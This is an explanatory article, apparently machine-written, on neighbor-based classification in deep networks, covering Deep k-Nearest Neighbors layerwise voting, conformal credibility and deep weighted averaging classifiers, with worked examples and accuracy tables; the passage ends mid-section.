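# Neighbor-based classification in deep networks: layerwise votes, weighted averaging over training examples and conformal credibility

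## Neural classifiers, hidden representations and nearest neighbors

Neighbor-based classification labels a new item, such as a photograph, a sentence or a patient's record, by looking up the labeled examples most similar to it. In deep learning, these examples usually come from the neural network's training data, and the most similar ones are those closest in the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. Some systems replace the network's ordinary output with the labels of these neighbors, others compare the two, and many researchers use neighbors only to study what a network has learned. Much of the appeal is practical, because a doctor or a content moderator can read a short list of training examples but not millions of network weights.

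### Layers and the softmax head

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or rabbit. A deep neural network does this in steps, or layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using adjustable numbers (the weights), applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list on. A network with $L$ layers is therefore a chain of functions:

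$$f(x) = f_L(f_{L-1}(\dots f_1(x)\dots))$$

Training sets the network's weights, which start at random values. The network computes a prediction for a labeled example, a loss function measures the error, and the training algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats these steps over a large collection of examples, usually many times.

The last step is nearly always a softmax head, which turns class scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose the last hidden layer outputs the vector $r$. The head multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$, which gives one score $h_k$ for each of the $c$ classes. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, write the conversion from scores to probabilities as:

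$$P(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{c}\exp(h_j)}$$

If the scores for a photograph are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts cat, and its softmax confidence, the probability of the predicted class, is 0.67. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so the much lower scores −8, −9 and −10 give the same three probabilities. The head also has no output for "none of these".

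### Representations and distance

A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers the layer produces for it. A network has as many representations of a photograph as it has layers, and they differ in size. In the image classifiers that Papernot and McDaniel studied in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), the first layers each output tens of thousands of numbers.

Two representations $a$ and $b$ from the same layer are points in the same space, so one can measure the distance between them. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, $a \cdot b / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$, which ignores their lengths, and cosine distance is 1 minus that. The choice of distance can change which stored example is nearest. For a new input at (3, 4) and stored examples at (6, 8) and (4, 3), the second example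 is nearer in Euclidean distance (1.4 against 5), but the first is nearer in cosine distance because it points in the same direction as the input (similarity 1 against 0.96).

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank the examples identically if every vector is first rescaled to length 1, since squared Euclidean distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. For testing models of satellite and other geographic imagery, *geo-eval-harness* (2026) specifies Euclidean distance, while *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) reports cosine similarity on rescaled vectors. A single dimension whose values are much larger than the others can also dominate Euclidean distance. To correct for this, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation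 before measuring distances.

### The neighbor vote

The k-nearest-neighbor rule needs a store of labeled examples, a distance and a number $k$. It finds the $k$ stored examples closest to the new input and returns the most common label among them:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{i \in N_k(x)} \mathbb{1}\{y_i = c\}$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest examples, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when example $i$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the five nearest examples, in order, are a cat, two dogs and two more cats. The classifier predicts cat with $k=1$, dog with $k=3$ by two votes to one, and cat again with $k=5$ by three votes to two. Some versions give closer neighbors more weight, which makes the prediction less sensitive to $k$.

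Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, credits Fix and Hodges with first suggesting nearest neighbor classification in the early 1950s. It became famous after Cover and Hart (1967) proved, in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, that with an unlimited supply of stored examples the single nearest neighbor errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. To see why with two classes, suppose that inputs like $x$ belong to class A with probability $p$. The best possible guess is the more likely class, which is wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$. In an unlimited store, the nearest neighbor lies so close to $x$ that its label is in effect a second draw with the same $p$. The rule errs when the two draws differ, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, and this is at most twice $\min(p, 1-p)$. At $p=0.9$, the best guess is wrong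 10% of the time and the neighbor's label is wrong 18% of the time.

The guarantee assumes an unlimited store of examples, and a classifier with a limited store can fall well short of it. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of store size on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used representations from SigLIP 2, a model trained on images paired with text. With one stored image per class, the nearest neighbor was right 46.57% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73.35% with ten per class and $k=9$, and to 86.61% with the whole training set.

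### Why raw pixels and words are a poor guide

The nearest-neighbor rule doesn't require a neural network; it could compare photographs pixel by pixel. One problem with doing so is the number of dimensions. A small color image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers. The Amazon product reviews that Card and colleagues used have a vocabulary of 144,000 words, and describing a review by its word counts makes each word a dimension. Any realistic set of stored examples is sparse in spaces that large. Distances also tend to even out, so the nearest example is hardly nearer than the rest.

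Distance between raw inputs is also a poor measure of how similar their content is. Shifting a photograph of a cat a few pixels to the left changes many of its pixel values, while a photograph of a dog on the same lawn in the same light may match the original closely. If sentences are represented by their word counts, "the film was good" and "the film was not good" are a Euclidean distance of 1 apart because they differ by one word. "A superb picture" means nearly the same as the first sentence but lies 2.6 away from it because they share no words.

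A trained network provides a better space for comparing inputs. The softmax head can separate classes only with linear boundaries, so training pushes the layers below it to move inputs of different classes apart. Papernot and McDaniel observed this in a traffic sign classifier by finding the 75 nearest training examples to each test image at every layer and counting the different labels among them. The number fell from the first layers to the last, so neighbors in the later layers mostly shared a label. Which inputs are close in those layers depends on the training classes. For example, two photographs can be close because both show tennis players, even if they otherwise look different.

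Changing only the representation in which distances are measured can more than double a nearest-neighbor classifier's accuracy. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) compares two image encoders (networks that output a representation and no label) on 218 classes of ancient signs, using the same test images and the same ten-nearest-neighbor rule. Accuracy was 7.79% with an encoder trained on ImageNet photographs and 16.29% with one trained for cuneiform. Both figures are low, though random guessing would score under 0.5%.

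Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed explaining a trained model's prediction by showing the most similar training cases, using the model itself to measure similarity. For a neural network, this meant comparing the activations of its hidden units. They intended the method for medicine, where a clinician who cannot follow a network's calculations can still judge whether an earlier patient resembles the current one.

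### Replacing, checking and reading

Researchers since then have put neighbors to three uses, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

Neighbors can replace the softmax head. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Interpretable by Design*, fine-tuned three language models to detect toxic speech and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then replaced the final step with four kinds of simple classifier, including a vote of the five nearest training examples, applied to the representations in the next-to-last layer. Depending on the dataset, 12% to 27% of the comparisons with the original model showed a statistically significant difference, some for the better and some for the worse. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, also found little difference on a sentence-pair task, with 81.2% accuracy using softmax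 and 81.0% using neighbors. They used Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), which Papernot and McDaniel designed to pool neighbor votes from the layers of an already trained network. Card and colleagues' deep weighted averaging classifier (DWAC) instead trains without a softmax head and predicts from a distance-weighted sum of training labels.

Replacement also makes a classifier easier to extend. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024) describes a store that pairs image representations from a fixed encoder with their labels, and new images can be added to it without further training.

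A classifier can keep its softmax head and use neighbors to check its predictions. In the scheme of Rajani and colleagues, the softmax prediction stands whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, a distance-weighted vote among the nearest training examples determines the label. With a threshold of 0.7, the photograph that scored 0.67 for cat would go to this vote, which might change the label. A system can also leave the prediction unchanged and report any disagreement with the neighbors to a person.

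In the reading use, the neighbor vote measures what a layer holds and makes no decisions. The researcher freezes a network, runs the vote on one layer's representations and takes its accuracy as a sign of what that layer holds, as in the cuneiform comparison. An advantage is that the researcher fits no extra classifier, so a good score cannot come from one. However, a layer can hold information that the rest of the network never uses, so a high score does not establish how the network reached any particular answer.

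### True labels and predicted labels

Each stored example carries either the label recorded in the dataset, usually called the true label, or the label the network predicts for it. Papernot and McDaniel count recorded labels, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe the same method with predicted labels.

Suppose that, of the ten training images closest to a new one, the dataset labels seven as dogs and three as cats, but the network classifies all ten as dogs. "Dog" then has the support of 70% of the neighbors by dataset label and 100% by predicted label. The first figure measures how well the training data support the answer, while the second measures how consistently the network behaves in that region, even if it is consistently wrong there. The two figures are equal if the network classifies every training example correctly, so the distinction matters most for hard examples, noisy datasets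 and networks that fit their training data imperfectly.

Volkov and colleagues cite an estimate that around 20% of ImageNet's labels have some kind of problem. A neighbor vote counts recorded labels, including any wrong ones, but one wrong label among nine or ten neighbors will rarely change the result.

### Data for training, calibration and testing

Researchers fit the network's weights on a training set, which normally also fills the store, and measure accuracy on a test set that the network has not processed in training. They need a third, held-out validation set to choose settings such as $k$, because picking the value that scores best on the test set overstates accuracy. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) fills the store with 80% of the labeled training images, selects the settings on the other 20%, and uses the test images only at the end. Volkov and colleagues instead reported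 each encoder's accuracy at the $k$ that scored highest on the evaluation images. This probably inflated their results only slightly, since SigLIP 2 scored between 86.33% and 86.61% for every $k$ from 7 to 11.

Some methods hold out another part of the data, the calibration set. For each example in it, they compute a nonconformity score, which measures how badly an input paired with a label fits the training data. They then rank a new input's score against the calibration scores. This procedure is the core of conformal prediction, a statistical technique for attaching error guarantees to predictions.

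Calibrated probabilities are something different, despite the name. They match observed frequencies, so about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are right. To test calibration, researchers group test inputs by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Results for softmax vary. Guo and colleagues (2017), whom Wallace and colleagues cite, found that the confidence of neural networks on held-out examples far exceeded their accuracy. Card and colleagues measured average gaps of only 0.005 to 0.029 for the softmax models in their nine datasets, but these were fairly small networks. Calibration is also a property of averages, so a model that assigns 50% to each class for every input is perfectly calibrated on a task with two equally common classes, even though it can't tell them apart.

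Good calibration on test data does not show how reliable a classifier's confidence is on out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data. If a network trained on handwritten digits receives the letter B, its softmax head must still divide a total probability of 1 among the ten digits. The plain neighbor vote has the same defect, because there are always $k$ nearest examples, however remote. Five neighbors labeled 8 produce a unanimous vote whether they lie at distance 2 or 200. To distinguish these cases, a method has to use the distances themselves or compare the pattern of neighbors with what is normal for familiar inputs.

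An even split in probability between two labels is equally hard to interpret. Papernot and McDaniel point out that the input may be ambiguous, like a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, or it may resemble nothing in training, so that the network is extrapolating. The first case requires a clearer image, and the second requires different training data.

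## How Deep k-Nearest Neighbors pools votes from every layer

Papernot and McDaniel designed Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to return a label and two numbers, confidence and credibility, that measure how well the training data support that label.

The argument for using every layer in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors is that errors arise within the network. A photograph of a panda starts out in the right class, because the photograph is its own first representation. If the network labels it a school bus, at least one layer must have moved it away from the other pandas and toward the buses. Neighbors in the last layer show only where the photograph ended up, while neighbors in all the layers can also show that it began somewhere else.

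### The algorithm

The preparation happens once. Papernot and McDaniel run every training example through the network and record each layer's output alongside the example's label in the dataset. A network with four layers therefore has four stores, each holding the whole training set in a different representation. For a new input $x$, the algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Run $x$ through the network and keep its representation at each of the $l$ layers.
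2. At each layer $\lambda$, find the $k$ training examples whose representations have the highest cosine similarity to that of $x$, using locality-sensitive hashing, a fast approximate search.
3. Collect the recorded labels of those $k$ examples, repeats included, in a list $\Omega_\lambda$.
4. For each candidate label $j$, count the neighbors at all layers whose label is not $j$. This count is the nonconformity score.
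5. Convert each score into a p-value by ranking it against the scores of the calibration set, and return the label with the largest p-value.

Step 4 in symbols is:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\right|$$

A low score means that few neighbors contradict the label. Suppose a network has three layers, $k$ is 5, and the neighbors of a new photograph have these labels:

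| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled votes | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Nonconformity score | 4 | 12 | 14 |

Of the 15 neighbors from the three layers, 11 are cats, so 4 have a label other than "cat". Similarly, 12 have a label other than "dog" and 14 have a label other than "fox". In general, if $V_j$ is the number of pooled votes for label $j$, then $\alpha(x,j) = kl - V_j$, so the label with the most votes always has the lowest score.

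The p-value of a label is the share of calibration scores at least as large as its own score. A lower score never gives a smaller p-value, so, ties aside, the label with the most pooled votes has the largest p-value. If every calibration score were 3 or less, all three labels in the example would have a p-value of 0, and step 5 would not determine a prediction even though cat has 11 of the 15 votes. Papernot and McDaniel report that equal p-values are uncommon in practice. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, avoid the problem by predicting the label with the largest sum of per-layer vote shares. For the photograph, the sums are 2.2 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.2 for fox.

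### What the sum ignores

The formula does not depend on which layer a neighbor came from. If the table is reversed, so that layer 1 has five cats and layer 3 has two cats, two dogs and a fox, the totals are still 11, 3 and 1, and the scores are still 4, 12 and 14. But the two networks behave very differently. In the original order, the neighbors are mixed at first and agree by the end, which is the pattern Papernot and McDaniel found for ordinary traffic signs. In the reversed order, the photograph's neighbors are all cats at first, but cats and dogs are equally common among them just before the network decides.

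Papernot and McDaniel describe DkNN as detecting changes in neighbor labels between lower and higher layers. It does so only indirectly, by adding up the disagreeing neighbors across all layers. A score of 5 could come from one layer whose five neighbors all have another label, or from one or two such neighbors at each layer.

The sum also gives an early layer the same weight as a late one. Suppose the input is a photo of a cat on a lawn, and its five neighbors at layer 1 are all photos of dogs on lawns. If the neighbors are three dogs and two cats at layer 2, and five cats at layer 3, which separates the classes best, dog still wins by 8 votes to 7.

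Early layers usually do less harm than this because their neighbors tend to have mixed labels. Evenly spread votes add the same amount to every label, so they don't change the ranking. In the first example, layer 1 has as many dogs as cats and doesn't change cat's lead over dog. But it accounts for three of the four disagreements with "cat", so even a typical cat will rarely score 0. A score is therefore hard to interpret until step 5 ranks it against the calibration scores.

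### Accuracy on small networks

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and GTSRB (43 types of traffic sign). Their networks were small even for 2018. Each had three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by one fully connected output layer, or two fully connected layers for the traffic signs. The MNIST network has about 710,000 weights. With $k=75$, each MNIST image receives 300 votes, 75 from each of the network's four layers.

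Li and colleagues later reimplemented the method with the same $k$ and added FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They also tested a neighbor vote at the last convolutional layer alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Softmax, original | DkNN, original | Softmax, rebuilt | One-layer vote, rebuilt | DkNN, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.17 | 98.98 | 98.89 |
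| SVHN | 90.6 | 90.9 | 89.93 | 88.37 | 90.35 |
| GTSRB | 93.4 | 93.6 | – | – | – |
| FashionMNIST | – | – | 91.22 | 89.87 | 90.28 |

DkNN's accuracy is within one percentage point of the softmax head's on every dataset. Its small gains on SVHN and GTSRB are weak evidence that it is more accurate, since Papernot and McDaniel report one figure per dataset and don't measure variation between training runs. The SVHN gain also appeared in the rebuilt version. On MNIST, a difference of 0.1 points is about ten test images.

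The pooled vote beat the one-layer vote by two points on SVHN and by 0.4 points on FashionMNIST, but was slightly worse on MNIST. Earlier layers evidently hold useful information about house numbers that the last convolutional layer has lost, though these results do not show what that information is.

### Choosing the layers, k and the distance

Every layer contributes $k$ votes, whatever its size. In the MNIST network, the first layer outputs 12,544 numbers per image and the last outputs 10, but both contribute 75 votes. Counting votes thus avoids comparing distances between layers of different sizes and scales.

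The drawback is that the votes are not independent. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so the same training image can be a neighbor at several layers and be counted several times. Choosing which outputs to treat as layers therefore also weights the votes. A network with ten similar layers in the middle and two distinctive ones at the end would get most of its votes from the middle.

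Papernot and McDaniel chose $k=75$ by grid search, trying a range of values and keeping the best. They do not specify which examples they used to compare the values. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, instead set $k$ to $n^{0.4}$ rounded up, where $n$ is the number of stored examples. This gives 82 for 60,000 examples. They found that DkNN detected abnormal inputs about as well with this rule as with other values of $k$.

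A large $k$ is riskier where classes are small or hard to tell apart. If a class has only 40 training examples and $k$ is 75, at least 35 of the neighbors of any input from that class must have other labels. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* reports that accuracy on ImageNet falls as $k$ grows if all neighbors have equal votes, because the distant ones have too much influence. When each neighbor is instead weighted by $1/(2+\text{rank})$, the tenth counts for much less than the first, and accuracy rises with $k$ and then levels off.

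The evidence favors cosine similarity over Euclidean distance, at least for small datasets. *Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors* (2023) tested both measures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images each, using a method that gives the nearest training examples a share in each prediction. The method improved accuracy with either measure, but more with cosine similarity. The paper's explanation is that 50,000 points are sparse in a space of at least 512 dimensions, and that Euclidean distance suits larger training sets better.

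Deeper layers also tended to give better results in those tests, except for the last layer. Its outputs are so similar within a class that they barely distinguish one member from another. In DkNN, the labels of the last layer's neighbors therefore mostly match the network's own decision and add little evidence about it.

### Storage and search

DkNN has to store each training example's output at every layer it uses. For MNIST, the published filter sizes imply layer outputs of 12,544, 3,200, 128 and 10 numbers, or 15,882 per image. At 4 bytes per number, the outputs for the 60,000 training images take up 3.8 gigabytes, compared with 47 megabytes for the images themselves at one byte per pixel. The first layer accounts for 79% of the 3.8 gigabytes.

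An exact search compares the new image with every stored one, which takes about 950 million multiplications (15,882 × 60,000). The network needs about 8.6 million to classify the image, so the search takes roughly 110 times as many. A graphics processor can still do the search in well under a second, but the work grows in proportion to the training set.

Locality-sensitive hashing reduces the number of comparisons. The simplest version for cosine similarity draws random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane a vector lies on. Two vectors at an angle of 18° fall on the same side of a random plane 90% of the time, and two at right angles 50% of the time. With ten planes, the vectors at 18° fall on the same side of every plane with probability 0.35, and those at right angles with probability 0.001. The algorithm uses, say, 20 independent sets of planes and keeps every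 stored example that matches the new one on all ten planes of at least one set. This finds nearly all of the close vectors but only about 2% of those at right angles, and the algorithm computes exact similarities only for the examples it keeps.

Papernot and McDaniel use a more refined algorithm whose hash functions depend on the stored data. Any such method can miss a true neighbor, which matters little when 75 others vote. The hash tables speed up the search but do not reduce the memory that the stored representations take up. To also save memory, Raghuram and colleagues first project each representation onto fewer dimensions.

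The storage problem is much larger for current image models. A common vision transformer, ViT-L/14, has 24 main layers, called blocks, and each block outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers for an ordinary photograph. Storing all of them for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 32 terabytes. Storing one summary vector per block would take 126 gigabytes, and storing only the last block's would take 5.2 gigabytes.

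*Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) compresses last-layer vectors to 256 numbers of 2 bytes each. At that size, storing a vector from each of the 24 blocks for every training image would take about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics card. Storage alone is therefore no longer a strong reason to ignore the earlier layers, although compression may discard some of their information.

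### Selecting and weighting layers

Later methods that depart from the equal sum either keep one layer or treat the layers differently.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, take votes from only the third convolutional layer of the MNIST network. They chose it as a compromise between accuracy on normal images and resistance to adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. With $k=75$ and Euclidean distance, the vote at this layer classified 98.70% of images correctly, against 98.78% for the network's softmax head and 94.57% for a vote on raw pixels. The layer outputs only 128 numbers per image, so storing them for the training set takes 31 megabytes, less than the original images, and an exact search takes little compute. For a digit classifier, this single layer thus gives almost all the accuracy of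 the pooled vote with under 1% of its storage.

The best layer depends on the purpose. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, observed that the conflict between accuracy and resistance to attack grows sharply in deeper layers. They therefore trained the network on adversarial images and weighted the stored normal and adversarial examples rather than the layers.

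Layer weights can also be learned. *Unity is strength* (2021) describes a detector of adversarial inputs that computes a score at each layer from the distances to the $k$ nearest normal examples. A logistic regression then combines the scores, multiplying each by a fitted weight, adding them up and converting the sum into a probability. Fitting those weights requires adversarial examples, and Raghuram and colleagues object that detectors trained this way often fail on attacks that were not in their training data.

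Raghuram and colleagues' own method needs no such examples. They estimate what mix of neighbor labels is normal at each layer for inputs that the network assigns to a given class, using labeled data on which the network was not trained. If $k_i$ of the $k$ neighbors have label $i$, and the normal share of that label is $\pi_i$, they measure the deviation at the layer as:

$$T = \sum_i k_i \log \frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}$$

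Labels with no neighbors contribute nothing to the sum. The cat example shows how this takes the order of the layers into account. Suppose the normal shares of cat, dog and fox neighbors for photographs classified as cats are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 at layer 1, and 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 at layer 3. In the original order, the deviation is 0 at layer 1 and 0.1 at layer 3, so the photograph looks normal. In the reversed order, the deviation is 4.6 at layer 1 and 8.6 at layer 3, so the photograph stands out. DkNN's score is the same for both orders.

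Deviations vary in size from layer to layer, so Raghuram and colleagues convert each one into a p-value before combining them. One way they combine the p-values is Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms. This method assumes that the tests are independent, but tests on successive layers are not, so they partly compensate by also testing pairs of layers together. An alternative designed for dependent tests did no better. Their method detected out-of-distribution images better than DkNN in every comparison, but it differs from DkNN in several ways, so the improvement cannot be credited to the treatment of layers alone.

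### Neighbor votes in large image models

Neighbor votes are now a routine test of large image models, but they generally use one representation per image. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* stores only the last layer's output. With a 300-million-weight DINOv2 encoder, its ImageNet accuracy was 81.1% using the single nearest neighbor, 83.2% using an equal vote and 83.6% using the rank-weighted vote. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) also uses one representation per image and reports accuracy at the best of five values of $k$ between 5 and 100.

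*Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) applies nearest-neighbor voting to diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It uses features from one chosen block to compare each of 50,000 test images with all 1,281,167 training images. The 20 nearest neighbors vote with weight $\exp(s/0.07)$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity, so a neighbor with similarity 0.9 counts about four times as much as one with similarity 0.8. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* pools votes across image patches, but only within the last layer.

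Some recent work on transformers does favor using several layers. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) argues that a transformer's layers are so similar that picking the best one misses evidence spread across them. It also criticizes Uselis and colleagues, who classified from intermediate layers, for choosing those layers with validation data from the target setting, which is often impractical in deployment. Its method combines the layers' representations, so its results don't show whether pooling neighbor votes would help as much.

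## Deep weighted averaging over training examples

DkNN takes neighbor votes in a network trained only to separate the classes at the softmax head. Card and colleagues instead train the network on the neighbor rule. In their deep weighted averaging classifier (DWAC), every training example votes, and closer examples count for more. The classifier uses only the last layer's representation.

### Nadaraya-Watson regression

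The rule comes from a method for predicting a number from similar past cases, which Nadaraya and Watson each published in 1964. The quantity to estimate is the average outcome among cases with input $x$. Real data rarely contain several cases with exactly the same input, so the method averages over all cases and gives the nearby ones more weight:

$$\hat{m}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i} y_i\,K(x, x_i)}{\sum_{j} K(x, x_j)}$$

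The kernel $K$ is largest when two inputs coincide and shrinks as they move apart. Suppose three past patients stayed in hospital for 2, 4 and 10 days, and their similarity to a new patient gives them weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The predicted stay is the weighted average, 4.2 / 1.3, or about 3.2 days, whereas the plain average is 5.3 days.

For classification, the outcome $y_i$ becomes 1 if example $i$ belongs to a given class and 0 otherwise, so the weighted average is that class's share of the total weight. The shares sum to 1 across classes because each example's weight counts toward exactly one class.

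Because distances between raw inputs are a poor guide, DWAC applies the method to the output of a neural network.

### Class probability as a share of the weight

DWAC keeps all the layers of an ordinary classifier, including the final matrix $W$ and vector $b$, and removes only the softmax conversion. The output vector $h$ is then no longer a list of class scores. It is a position in a space that can have any number of dimensions, and the probability of class $k$ depends on which training examples lie near it:

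$$P(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} w(h,h_i)}{\sum_{i} w(h,h_i)}, \qquad w(h,h_i) = \exp\left(-\|h-h_i\|^2\right)$$

The general form of this kernel divides the squared distance by $2\sigma$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls. Statisticians normally have to tune the bandwidth, but Card and colleagues fix it at one half, which makes the divisor 1. In principle this loses no flexibility, because training can adjust the scale of $W$ instead. Doubling every entry of $W$ quadruples all the squared distances, which has the same effect as dividing $\sigma$ by four.

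Suppose a training set has five examples, two of class A and three of class B:

| Class | Squared distance | Weight | Weight if every squared distance is 5 larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.0055 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.0041 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.0037 |
| B | 2 | 0.14 | 0.0009 |
| B | 4 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

Class A has a total weight of 1.43 and class B has 0.70, so $P(A)$ is 1.43 / 2.13, or 0.67. An equal vote of all five examples would have gone to B by three to two. The two nearest examples, both from A, determine the label, because the other three have a combined weight of 0.70 and could not outweigh them whatever their labels were. But a reader who saw only those two would see unanimous support for A and miss the 33% probability of B.

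The last column shows that $P(A)$, like the softmax head's probabilities, doesn't reflect how far the new example is from the training examples overall. Adding 5 to every squared distance multiplies every weight by $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067. Class A's total falls from 1.43 to about 0.01, but B's falls in the same proportion, so $P(A)$ stays at 0.67. This can happen if the stored representations all lie in a plane and the new one moves perpendicularly out of it by $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2 units.

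Moving away from the data usually makes the predicted probability more extreme. If the store has one example of class A at position 0 on a line and one of class B at position 1, an input at position 2 gets a probability of 0.95 for B. An input at position 5 gets 0.9999, even though B's weight is about one ten-millionth. Card and colleagues found that DWAC, like softmax, tends to assign high probabilities to out-of-distribution images, so they base their credibility score on the total weight before the division.

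Two cases from the income dataset illustrate the difference. The model assigns a 31-year-old man to the group earning $50,000 or less, and his five nearest training examples each have a weight of 0.999. It assigns a 30-year-old woman to the higher-earning group, and the weights of her five nearest examples range from 0.883 down to 0.460. Both predictions have high probability, but hers has low credibility. Her five nearest neighbors differ in age, education and occupation, but all share her unusual entry of 99,999 for capital gains. This suggests that the entry drove the prediction, though the weights do not confirm it.

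### Training on minibatches

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. Computing that probability exactly would require the distance from each example to the whole training set, whose representations change with every update of the network. Card and colleagues approximate it within a minibatch, the small random group of examples that the training algorithm processes in one step. Each example $j$ in a batch $\mathcal{B}$ gets its prediction from the others:

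$$\hat{P}(y_j=k \mid x_j) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B},\, i \neq j,\, y_i=k} w(h_j,h_i)}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B},\, i \neq j} w(h_j,h_i)}$$

The formula leaves out the example being predicted because its distance to itself is 0, which would give it the largest possible weight, 1. If it were included, the network could push all the examples far apart, so that each one predicted its own label. The loss would be close to zero, but the representation would be useless for new inputs. In *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator*, Shen and Chen (2025) tested a medical method derived from this one on three real patient datasets and found that training without this exclusion gave worse results in most cases.

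If no other example in a training batch shares an example's label, the formula gives its true label a probability of 0, and the loss is infinite. With 20 equally common classes, this happens to about 20% of the examples in a batch of 32, but to only 0.15% in a batch of 128. With 1,000 classes, it happens to 88% even in a batch of 128. A practical implementation therefore needs large batches, a small constant added to the probabilities, or batches that contain several examples of each class.

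Training took a similar number of epochs, or passes through the training set, as with softmax, but each epoch took about 50% longer. Most of the extra time went into computing a representation of every training example after each epoch, because measuring accuracy on the validation set requires all of these representations. Computing distances within a batch added little.

For a new input, DWAC uses the weights of all the training examples, as in the original formula, but it needs to store only their final representations. At ten numbers per image, the 60,000 MNIST digits would take up 2.4 megabytes, compared with 3.8 gigabytes for DkNN's four layers.

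### Accuracy and calibration on nine datasets

Card and colleagues compared DWAC with softmax networks of the same size on images, text, and tables of personal, forest and loan data. They trained each model five times on different splits of the training data. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and observed accuracy, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, DWAC | Calibration error, softmax | Calibration error, DWAC |
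|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Lending Club (loans) | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Subjectivity (sentences) | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Stack Overflow (question titles) | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
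| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

The accuracy gap between softmax and DWAC is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on Covertype. On the other eight datasets it is between 0.001 and 0.003, and Card and colleagues call the two models indistinguishable. However, softmax is ahead on all nine, which would happen by chance about once in 512 attempts if the two methods were equally accurate. DWAC therefore probably does get one to three fewer answers right per thousand, which is a small loss for most purposes.

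Softmax has the lower calibration error on five datasets, including all three tabular ones, and DWAC has the lower error on both image datasets and the two sets of longer reviews. Card and colleagues did not aim for the best possible accuracy on any task.

The output vector in DWAC can be any size. With two numbers per image, accuracy on Fashion MNIST falls slightly, but one can plot the whole training set without further compression. In that plot, the three kinds of footwear lie near each other, and shirts lie between t-shirts and pullovers. A similar plot of Amazon reviews runs gradually from one star to five, although the model treats the star ratings as unrelated categories.

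### Agreement between short and full explanations

The complete explanation of a DWAC prediction is a list of every training example with its weight. Nobody can read tens of thousands of entries, so in practice a user sees the top few. Card and colleagues measured how often the $k$ nearest examples alone give the same label as the full training set:

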